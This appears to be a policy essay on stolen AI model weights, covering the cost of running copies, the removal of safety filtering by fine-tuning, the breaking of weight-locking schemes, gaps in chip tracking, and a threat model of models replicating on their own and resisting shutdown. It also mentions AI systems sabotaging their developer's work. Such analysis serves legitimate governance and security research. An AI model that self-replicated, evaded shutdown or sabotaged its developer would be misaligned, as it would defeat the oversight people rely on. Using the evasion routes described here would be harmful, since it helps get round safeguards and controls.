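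OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the Mistral calculation for the models that thieves would most want. Some open models are already larger than Barnett's figure. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits, which is more than sixteen H100s can hold. If a closed model had ten trillion parameters, its 4-bit weights would fill 63 H100s, with no room left for working memory. Renting 64 would cost about $1.4 million a year on the assumptions above. Plenty of organisations could afford that, but the cluster would be four times the size of the largest one the agreement leaves unmonitored.

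In April 2026 MIRI also tightened the limit by capping chip memory at 1,280 GB, which permits nine H200s. The original version counted only computing speed, and an H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has much more memory. Someone could have legally kept sixteen H200s, with 2,256 GB between them, and run Kimi K3 on them. MIRI made the change to stop people from secretly training a model across thousands of small sites, but the new limit also reduces the size of model that someone can run unmonitored.

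A holder could get around the agreement's limit by compressing the weights further, or by keeping some of them in a server's ordinary memory, which is much slower but isn't counted. Barnett's "very likely" therefore seems right for a model of one or two trillion parameters and less certain for a much larger one. No such agreement exists today, so a holder needs only the money for the chips and a supplier willing to rent or sell them.

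### Ord's argument that stolen weights are worth less

The calculations so far leave out the extra computation that many models use to give better answers, for instance by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stealing weights would become less worthwhile if future progress came mainly from this extra computation. Suppose training computation stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while developers use a hundred times as much computation for each answer. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says falls about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the hundredfold inference. If the model were used on the scale of today's leading models, inference would make up most of the total cost.

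Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

The rule's 0.7 multiplier comes from studies that found that ten times more inference often improves a model about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. In Ord's example, someone trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and then uses 10,000 times the normal inference, which is four orders of magnitude. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations.

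The rule also works in reverse. If a model had one-tenth of the pre-training it needed, the holder would have to multiply inference by about 27 to compensate, since 10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27. With one-hundredth of the pre-training, the factor would be about 720.

Even multiplied by these factors, the cost of a task can be affordable, because the starting cost is very low. Suppose Mistral Large 4 normally uses 100,000 tokens on a task, which would cost about 15 cents on the rented machine. With a thousand times as much inference, the same task costs about $150 and takes seven hours. With 100,000 times as much, it costs under $15,000 and takes a month. A group could afford that for a few very hard problems, but not for everything it might use the model for. Ord himself points out that someone could use a very large factor on a small number of important tasks. His argument is therefore much stronger against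 mass use of a stolen model than against one well-chosen project, which might be all that a group planning a catastrophe needs.

The project is harder than these calculations suggest because the machine reaches its full output only when it works on many attempts in parallel. If the task required a single chain of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the thousandfold version would take 23 days and the 100,000-fold version more than six years.

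Ord warns that many methods of using more computation at inference reach a plateau, where more computation stops helping, and that getting past it takes substantial research by AI scientists. He doubts that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation could make good use of most of it. A thief who gets the weights but not the developer's methods for long reasoning may therefore hit a plateau early. But developers can also train a model to use long reasoning well, and the weights include the results of that training. Ord reports that OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching a plateau.

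The benefit also varies by task. Ord expects extra inference to help most where answers can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time. It should help a holder more with finding software flaws, where they can test each attempt on a computer, than with developing a biological weapon, where they can't check most results without a laboratory.

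### Whether inference stays expensive

Ord was describing one possible future, in which developers stop scaling up pre-training and rely on inference instead, and he said he didn't know whether it would happen. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that most recent progress probably hasn't come from unsustainable increases in inference. It separates two reasons why models now use more computation per task. One is that they think longer about the same problem, which is what concerns Ord, and the other is that people give them larger tasks. The second kind of growth is much less of an obstacle to a thief, who gets more finished work for the extra money.

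A model's "time horizon", as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Redwood Research, current frontier models do tasks of that length for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. If an expert would need 16 hours at $100 an hour, the model's attempt would cost about $48. Since half the attempts fail, a completed task would cost closer to $100, assuming that whoever holds the model can recognise the failures. If a stolen copy costs its holder about as much to run as a hosted model costs a customer, the cost of inference won't be much of a deterrent for tasks the model can do.

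Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. The price of running the newest models, however, rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. So the cost Ord describes applies to someone who has just stolen the best model in the world, but the same ability will soon cost much less.

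Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses the same range, a five- to tenfold yearly fall in cost, to answer a later essay in which Ord argued that inference would be a lasting expense. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. In Epoch's hypothetical example, the first AI able to do a certain job costs $50,000 to use, and a tenfold yearly fall brings the price down to $500 in two years.

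Epoch suggests caution about projecting this trend forward. Some models may be too small to be good general agents, however their developers train them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle but do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how much the cost of real work has fallen.

Another reason a thief shouldn't expect a fivefold fall every year is that much of the improvement comes from new models that do the same work with fewer parameters or tokens. Someone with a fixed set of weights benefits only from cheaper chips and better software for running the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on Gundlach and colleagues' work, attributes a factor of about 1.3 a year to hardware and 3.2 to better algorithms, with a wide range of uncertainty (1.5 to 6.8) on the second. If a holder's inference cost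 $1 million a year and only hardware improved, the bill two years later would be about $590,000. With the full benefit of both, it would be about $57,000. A real holder's bill would be between the two, because some algorithmic gains come from software that works with old weights.

Hardware may be improving faster for agents than the factor of 1.3 implies. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If better chips explain the difference, an unchanged treaty limit that counts only computing speed would permit more inference each year, which is a further argument for MIRI's memory limit. Rents could still go up, and a thief who rents chips would have to compete with legitimate customers. Epoch AI has warned that, on current trends, a shortage of computing power is likely to come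 soon and make access to frontier abilities more expensive, especially for agents with long inputs.

### How a holder's budget moves the threshold

Almost anyone capable of stealing the weights of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could pay to run one copy. Money only becomes a serious limit when a dangerous plan needs thousands of agents, very large amounts of inference or a much bigger model. A capability threshold therefore has to include a budget. For example, a threshold such as "the model can find serious flaws in widely used software" must also state how many tokens the model needs to find one and how many the holder can pay for.

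Ord's rule gives a rough idea of how much the budget matters. Spending a hundred times as much on each problem gains 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude, about the same as using a model with 25 times the pre-training. If a group that could spend $200,000 on inference needed a model of a certain level to carry out an attack, a state that could spend $20 million might manage with one trained on a twenty-fifth of the computation. The state would therefore probably cross the harm threshold earlier. A plateau would reduce this advantage, and so would any step in the plan that more computation can't speed up, such as growing a culture in a laboratory.

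## What can still limit use after a copy is out

Once someone else has a working copy of a model, the provider's servers can no longer limit its use, but other limits may remain. The developer may have built a limit into the weights before they were copied. Cloud companies and governments control many of the chips that the copy needs, and the police may be able to find whoever is running it. How close a copy is to the restraint threshold depends on how well these measures work against whoever holds it.

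### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A holder can train away a model's refusals for very little money. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that "unlearning" methods, which try to erase a dangerous subject from a finished model, are not much more durable. When outside researchers tested these methods by fine-tuning models (training them further) on the material they were supposed to forget, the best method lasted only several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights.

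A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

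The researchers tested the models on a public set of biology questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. When the models couldn't compare the answer choices, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering caused no loss on other subjects. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

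That attack is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps could do a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data. Getting the data could be harder. The datasets and tests that the biology questions came from cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would probably take more expertise to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who can rent a few chips, but a state with its own weapons scientists has people who could write the missing text.

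Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the missing data were easy to get. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and help biologists predict what a mutation will do. Filtering worked better on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance, for $47 to $79 of chip time for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also warns that attackers may be able to recover what developers filtered out of biology models.

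Newer methods leave a language model with less knowledge of a dangerous subject to begin with. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents reduced this only to about one-thirtieth. These fractions measure how little medical knowledge the model has at the start, which doesn't establish how much further training it would take to add that knowledge.

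Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, directly measured how much data a model needs to relearn what was filtered out of its training. They filtered out medical documents and, every 50 training steps, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This roughly twentyfold improvement grew with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's training data. It is also far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies define recovery differently: predicting medical text is easier than answering hard questions about it.

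Evidence from models that people use is more limited. OpenAI reduced the share of biology data used to train gpt-oss, its open-weight model. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest, so the filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of a filter matter a lot, but developers seldom publish them. Some developers filter for other things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

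Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Skill at AI research would be even harder to filter out, because a model sold to programmers has to be good at programming and machine learning.

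A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that a holder who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is reassuring if the answer is in one document, but less so if the work requires finding and combining many. Casper and colleagues know of no test on large models of whether an ignorant model with a search tool is as useful as a knowledgeable one, though human experts do search better than novices.

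Filtering protects only the version that the developer filtered, which is a problem if a model is stolen. A developer can choose to publish a model that lacks the filtered knowledge, but a thief takes whatever is on the servers. A laboratory with customers in medicine or security has good reason to keep a version with full knowledge there. One proposed alternative to filtering concentrates knowledge of a subject in certain weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights later. This would make a full version more likely to be on the servers because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, one training run produces both versions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested the idea only on very small models, of 64 and 254 million parameters, by removing knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles.

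### Copies that run slowly or need permission

A developer might also release weights in a form that gives correct answers but runs slowly, or runs only with permission. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, borrow methods from cryptography to define what such a scheme would have to achieve. Call the original weights W and the released version W′. The weakest requirement is that nobody can recover the original, so that for every efficient attacker A,

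Pr[A(W′) ≈ W] ≤ ε

where ε is a negligibly small probability. A stronger requirement is that nobody can get the model's answers with less computation than W′ is designed to need. Another is that someone shown two possible originals can't tell which one W′ came from. A scheme that meets either of these also meets the weakest one, because anybody who had recovered W could run it at full speed or compare it with the two candidates.

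Yang and colleagues then examined TaylorMLP, a prominent scheme that makes a model run up to about eight times slower. They recovered more than 99% of the protected weights in models with up to 13 billion parameters, for less than a dollar of computing. The scheme therefore failed all the requirements. Its designers had tested that it gave accurate answers and ran slowly, but hadn't defined security precisely or proved that the scheme met that definition.

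Stronger cryptography isn't practical for large models. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a developer could publish an encrypted model that only the developer could prepare inputs for. Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, at least tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. Locking a model to particular chips is closer to existing practice in ordinary software, but Casper and colleagues doubt it would be useful beyond niche applications.

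All these schemes assume that the attacker starts with the protected version. If a provider runs ordinary weights on its own servers and locks only the copies it hands out, a thief who gets into the servers can take weights that work without being unlocked. Locking would help against theft only if the provider also stored and ran the model in locked form, and if nobody could reach the weights before the provider locked them.

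### Chips and the companies that rent them out

Renting is the obvious way for a holder without chips to run a copy. A cloud company can check who a customer is before renting out a machine and can switch the machine off later, so it has some of the control that the provider has lost. It normally knows the customer's name, payment details and level of use, but not which weights are on the machine. An order for eight chips wouldn't attract much attention. A holder could also use a front company, a stolen account or a cloud company in a country that doesn't require checks. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent instead. Customer checks would then be more useful, because fewer people could avoid the checks by owning chips.

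Governments could also track the chips themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates how ready the necessary technology is. "High" means no technical obstacles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

| Measure | Who would operate it | Readiness | How a holder might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
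| Tracking chip shipments | Chip makers and distributors | High | Buy smuggled chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Governments | High | Use an undeclared site |
| Monitoring or restricting use at data-centre level | Data-centre owners and governments | High | Use a site too small to monitor |
| Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Governments | Medium | Keep some chips back |
| Chips that report their location | Chip makers and governments | Low | Use older chips |
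| Monitoring through the chips or their software | Chip makers and governments | Low | Use older chips or tamper with the software |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Sellers and governments | Low | Use a computer bought earlier |

MIRI calls the ideas in the paper preliminary, and a high rating means only that governments could begin, if they had the legal powers and the will. Several of the measures are also better at restricting training than inference. For example, limiting the connections between chips in a data centre would cripple a large training run but barely affect separate copies of a finished model, which hardly need to communicate. A remote switch that turns off the chips would stop inference too, but somebody would have to know which chips to turn off.

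Barnett describes two ways to police inference. Monitors could look for forbidden activities, such as work on biological weapons, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. The second seems more robust, because someone with a copy can disguise the purpose of a request more easily than they can hide that the model isn't approved. Both methods work only on monitored chips.

Gaps in chip tracking are a serious weakness when someone holding a copy needs so few chips. If the world had ten million AI chips and governments tracked 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for 12,500 machines with eight chips each. Chips that had to prove their location to work would help, but Barnett proposes them for the next generation of hardware, so chips already sold would keep working without the feature.

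*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says consumer computers should ideally be left alone unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computation. In either case, a government might have to monitor gaming PCs, for which monitoring technology is least ready.

### Getting copies back

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem even when a model has never left its developer. Training puts copies on many chips and regularly saves the weights. Tamper-proof logs might record all this copying, but someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, such as the electrical signals a chip gives off. The developer would be in the best position to do so. Monitoring could also begin after somebody had already made a copy.

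A government that can inspect a few known holders needs to know if one of them lets the weights spread, but it doesn't need proof of deletion. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's weights or behaviour, that can identify an individual copy. If each authorised holder's copy had its own watermark, investigators could trace a leaked copy to its source, which would give holders a reason to be careful. A thief's copy would have no mark identifying the thief, although statistical tests might still show that a suspicious model was descended from the stolen one. Watermarks don't prevent a copy from running, and researchers still struggle to make them hard to remove without making them easy to notice.

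Suppose each holder has a 99% chance of keeping the weights contained for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99ⁿ for n holders:

- 97% for three holders;
- 37% for a hundred;
- about 0.004% for a thousand.

OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it hosted the model. By contrast, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Removing a model from such a site makes it harder for new users to find, but a government could restrain people who already have a copy only through their hardware or by policing what they do with the model.

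### Copies without a human holder

Arrests, penalties and negotiations all require a person or organisation to deal with, and an AI system that replicated autonomously would not need one behind it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica only if it is complete and working, with the model's weights, its code and the software it needs to run. In the threat model that Barnett takes from METR, an autonomously replicating system would also adapt to attempts to shut it down.

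The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on the component tasks of replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned that this doesn't show a model could replicate itself under real conditions. One reason is that replication takes several steps. A model with a 60% chance at each of five consecutive tasks would complete all five only about 8% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a model can often retry after a failure, or lower, because one mistake might alert somebody who could shut it down.

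*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compares two studies from 2025 and concludes that one makes autonomous replication weakly plausible and the other makes it weakly implausible. Neither study demonstrated sustained replication against realistic obstacles, such as the need to obtain resources and avoid detection. Models have improved considerably since then, but the break-in at Hugging Face is only indirect evidence about replication, because the agents weren't copying their own weights.

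A replicating frontier model would still need hardware. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), it would have to steal or recreate its weights and might need specialised machines to run them. To get those machines, it would have to break into them or persuade a company to rent them to it, so data-centre security and customer checks would be among the most important remaining defences. According to the paper, containment will probably become much harder once self-replicating models can run on cheap, widely available hardware. The paper also describes the risk that people may deploy such models deliberately, in which case arresting those people wouldn't stop the copies.

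The remaining options could be drastic. A RAND report that Barnett cites considers shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. Barnett thinks even these might not be enough, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

### A sharp line or a rising cost

The restraint threshold depends on which measures are realistic, and that is largely a matter of cost. With H as the harm a copy could do and D as the catastrophic level, as before, the cost of restraining a copy is:

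C(w, h, t) = the lowest cost of any measures m for which H(w, h, t, m) < D

A copy crosses the restraint threshold when C, which counts lost freedom and economic damage as well as money, exceeds what governments can or will bear. If a known criminal group holds the only copy, C might be the cost of a police raid. For a published model that runs on eight chips, C could be the cost of monitoring every small cluster in the world. For a model that replicates itself on home computers, C might include the damage from shutting down the internet.

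Limiting use therefore gets harder with no obvious point at which it becomes impossible, although some events make it suddenly harder. One is publishing the weights, which can happen without any change in the model's capabilities. Others depend on the model, such as its becoming able to run on consumer hardware or to replicate without help. Some losses are also easier to reverse than others. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of AI chips as only difficult to reverse.

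He also concedes that there are no clear "points of no return" and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he concludes that they should act early. But the same uncertainty means that they could impose intrusive monitoring years before it is needed. His conclusion therefore assumes that acting too late would be much worse than acting too soon, which is reasonable if the danger is human extinction but harder to defend for a lower value of D.

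The amount governments are willing to spend on enforcement can also change. They would probably accept much more intrusive monitoring after a disaster than before one, so a copy they can't restrain one year could become possible to restrain the next. This wouldn't help against a harm that takes less time than building the monitoring system. Two evaluators could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it crosses the restraint threshold, because they expect governments to spend different amounts on enforcement. A restraint threshold has to specify the government's enforcement budget as well as the holder's budget.

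## Capability levels proposed as the threshold

Companies that train frontier models have set capability thresholds before knowing how much enforcement governments will fund. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the thresholds mostly concern four abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, automating AI research, and operating for long periods without people. For each ability, a copy of the weights can give its holder more than an account with the provider would, but the reasons and the holders who gain most differ.

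### Biological and chemical weapons

A weapons project would probably take months and many questions, which gives a provider repeated chances to notice it and close the account. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can keep the whole project hidden from the provider.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability the company tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI expects such a model to make attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. It would add little to a state's weapons programme.

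A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process itself if someone connected it to laboratory equipment. Help for experts is useful only to holders that have experts, and these include states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a typical holder for its own version of this threshold as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, such a team would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. So mainly states with mature programmes would gain little.

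In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3, its security standard for such models, to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats all of a model's safeguards) than from theft.

That is persuasive if the thief keeps the copy private, but less so if the thief publishes it. Suppose a jailbreak reaches 10,000 people and the provider fixes it after a week. Those people get 70,000 person-days of use without safeguards. If a leaked copy reaches the same number of people and nobody can recall it, they get 3.65 million person-days in the first year. Theft may therefore be about as dangerous as a jailbreak even if it is much less likely.

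### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model is Critical if, given the right tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

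OpenAI sells access to models at this level. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company released GPT-6.1 Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections built for an earlier Critical model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently considers the ability acceptable behind its own controls, but a stolen copy would lack most of them. Its holder could also rehearse an attack hundreds of times on a private copy of the target's software, without a provider that might notice the failed attempts.

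Criminal groups and small states that can't find zero-days themselves would gain the most. OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A large intelligence agency already has people who find such flaws, so it would mainly find more of them, and how many more would depend on how many tokens it could afford.

A stolen copy may also become less useful for attacks over time. The provider can give software makers access to the same model, so they can find and fix flaws that the thief would otherwise exploit. The stolen copy doesn't improve unless the thief trains it, while the provider's next model will probably be better at defence. Software fixes give less protection to industrial equipment that its owners rarely update.

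### Automating AI research

Customers can already use hosted models for AI research, and providers can't easily distinguish this from ordinary programming. Possessing the weights matters more once a developer has a model too valuable to sell access to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that as laboratories approach full automation of AI research, more of a model's economic value will come from the research it does inside the company than from serving customers. If a laboratory withheld such a model from customers, a rival could get it only by stealing it. A thief could also build a successor from the weights, which access to a hosted model rarely allows.

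Someone who steals an automated researcher still needs computing power for its experiments. To see how much this matters, suppose that the rate of progress depends equally on research labour L and on computing power for experiments K:

rate of progress = √(L × K)

Nobody knows the true relationship between AI labour, computing power and research progress. As an illustration, a thief with as much AI labour as the original developer but 1% of its computing power might progress a tenth as fast. Actual progress would be slower still, because the copies doing the research would need some of the same chips. A group with eight rented chips could therefore run some copies that program very well, but it would have almost no computing power for large experiments. A state or rival company with a hundred thousand chips could make much better use of the model. So the holders who gain most from research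 automation are nearly the opposite of those who gain most from basic help with weapons.

Anthropic is more concerned about weight theft at higher levels of research automation. In 2025 it wrote that the dangers from a lower level of automation generally depended on AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, rather than on stolen weights. For its current, much higher threshold, it recommends that a developer be able to argue that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe.

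### Operating without people

A hosted agent stops when its provider stops inference, but an exfiltrated copy can continue for as long as it has hardware. Such a copy is most useful to a holder with few staff, since it could let a few people run an operation that would otherwise need hundreds.

Developers nevertheless attach fewer security requirements to this ability than to the other three. OpenAI doesn't yet track long-range autonomy or autonomous replication the way it tracks weapons and hacking. It classes the first two as "Research Categories", which it studies because the threats aren't understood well enough to measure. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need stronger safeguards.

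Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest, with a level for stealth and situational awareness. This level is one of the company's new "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant rather than severe risks, and it requires only that Google judge its own security adequate.

This is reasonable if a self-sustaining model with no other dangerous abilities would do little damage. But autonomy also affects whether anyone could stop a copy, and none of the three developers has made that a reason to protect the weights more strongly.

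### RAND's five levels grade the defence

RAND's scale of security levels, from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, ranks a developer's defences by the attackers they would probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professionals who try opportunistic attacks.
- SL3 stops organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of leading state agencies.
- SL5 stops the top-priority operations of those agencies.

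None of the levels refers to the model. A company could guard an email summariser at SL5 or leave the weights of GPT-6 Astra at SL1. The distinction is easy to see if the expected harm from theft is written out for each possible thief h:

expected harm = sum over h of P(h copies the weights) × H(w, h, t, m)

H is again the greatest harm the thief could do with the copy. Better security reduces the probability P, and the model's capabilities affect H. The formula overstates the expected harm, since few thieves would do the worst they could.

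In this form, the formula suggests how to pair the two scales. SL3 should keep the weights from most of the relevant thieves if a capability is dangerous mainly in the hands of small groups, but it offers little protection if the danger comes mainly from states. However, a state might steal the weights and then lose, sell or publish them, so a model that mainly empowers terrorists may still need protection from states.

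Another approach is to aim for SL5, the highest security level, whatever the model can do. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which described RAND's work shortly before that work was published, the researchers wanted every frontier laboratory to make SL5 its goal. This avoids the need to measure capability, but SL5 is expensive and nobody has yet shown how to reach it.

### The draft standard for SL5

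Thiergart and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to specify SL5, in a preliminary draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026). They lead a non-profit task force that includes engineers from frontier laboratories, and they want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

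The design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated computer systems that each occupy a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails.

The limit works because weights are large:

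time to copy = size of the weights ÷ outbound data rate

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated a bandwidth of 1.4 megabytes a second for 72 chips running inference. A thief who could use all of it could copy the weights out in about 12 days. At a hundredth of that rate, it would take more than three years. But limiting the bandwidth would also restrict what the chips could legitimately send out, so it suits a laboratory whose models do research internally far better than one with millions of customers. The draft network supports development, training and internal use, but a company couldn't sell access to a model over the internet while keeping every copy inside the network.

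Several parts of the design may not work. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has poisoned. They also want some protections that current AI chips lack. For example, the weights have to be unencrypted while a chip is calculating with them, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks at that point.

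The draft applies to "covered models", meaning those that pass whatever capability threshold the developer has chosen for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind the full automation of AI research, but they give no test for it.

Some strategies also require limits on security. Barnett and Scher describe a possible world in which states deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening sabotage. For this to be stable, laboratories would need enough security to keep weights from terrorists, but not so much that rival states couldn't see their progress and interfere. They are doubtful about such a world, but it shows that two governments could agree about a model's abilities and still want different levels of security for it.

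### How companies pair capability with security

The three developers' policies connect capability to weight security in different ways.

| Developer and threshold | Defining phrase | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | OpenAI's own list of controls, such as layered defences, limited staff access and outside audits |
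| OpenAI, Critical (all tracked abilities) | "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent" | Not specified in the 2025 framework; OpenAI halts development until it has specified it |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | At least ASL-3; for the whole industry, precautions against opportunistic theft |
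| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | At least ASL-3; for the whole industry, roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic, automated research | "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" | Ambitious security research; for the whole industry, roughly SL4 |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | A recommended level for each capability, or whatever Google otherwise judges adequate |

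Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry itself. Until February 2026, it had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reason for the change: some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, and Anthropic could have fallen behind if it alone kept them. As a result, Anthropic could build a model past the CB-2 threshold without first reaching SL4.

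There are exceptions for models that cross the research threshold. Anthropic promises to delay as long as necessary if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. It also thinks that a developer needn't defend its weights against rivals under a credible safety regime, because they would handle a stolen copy responsibly.

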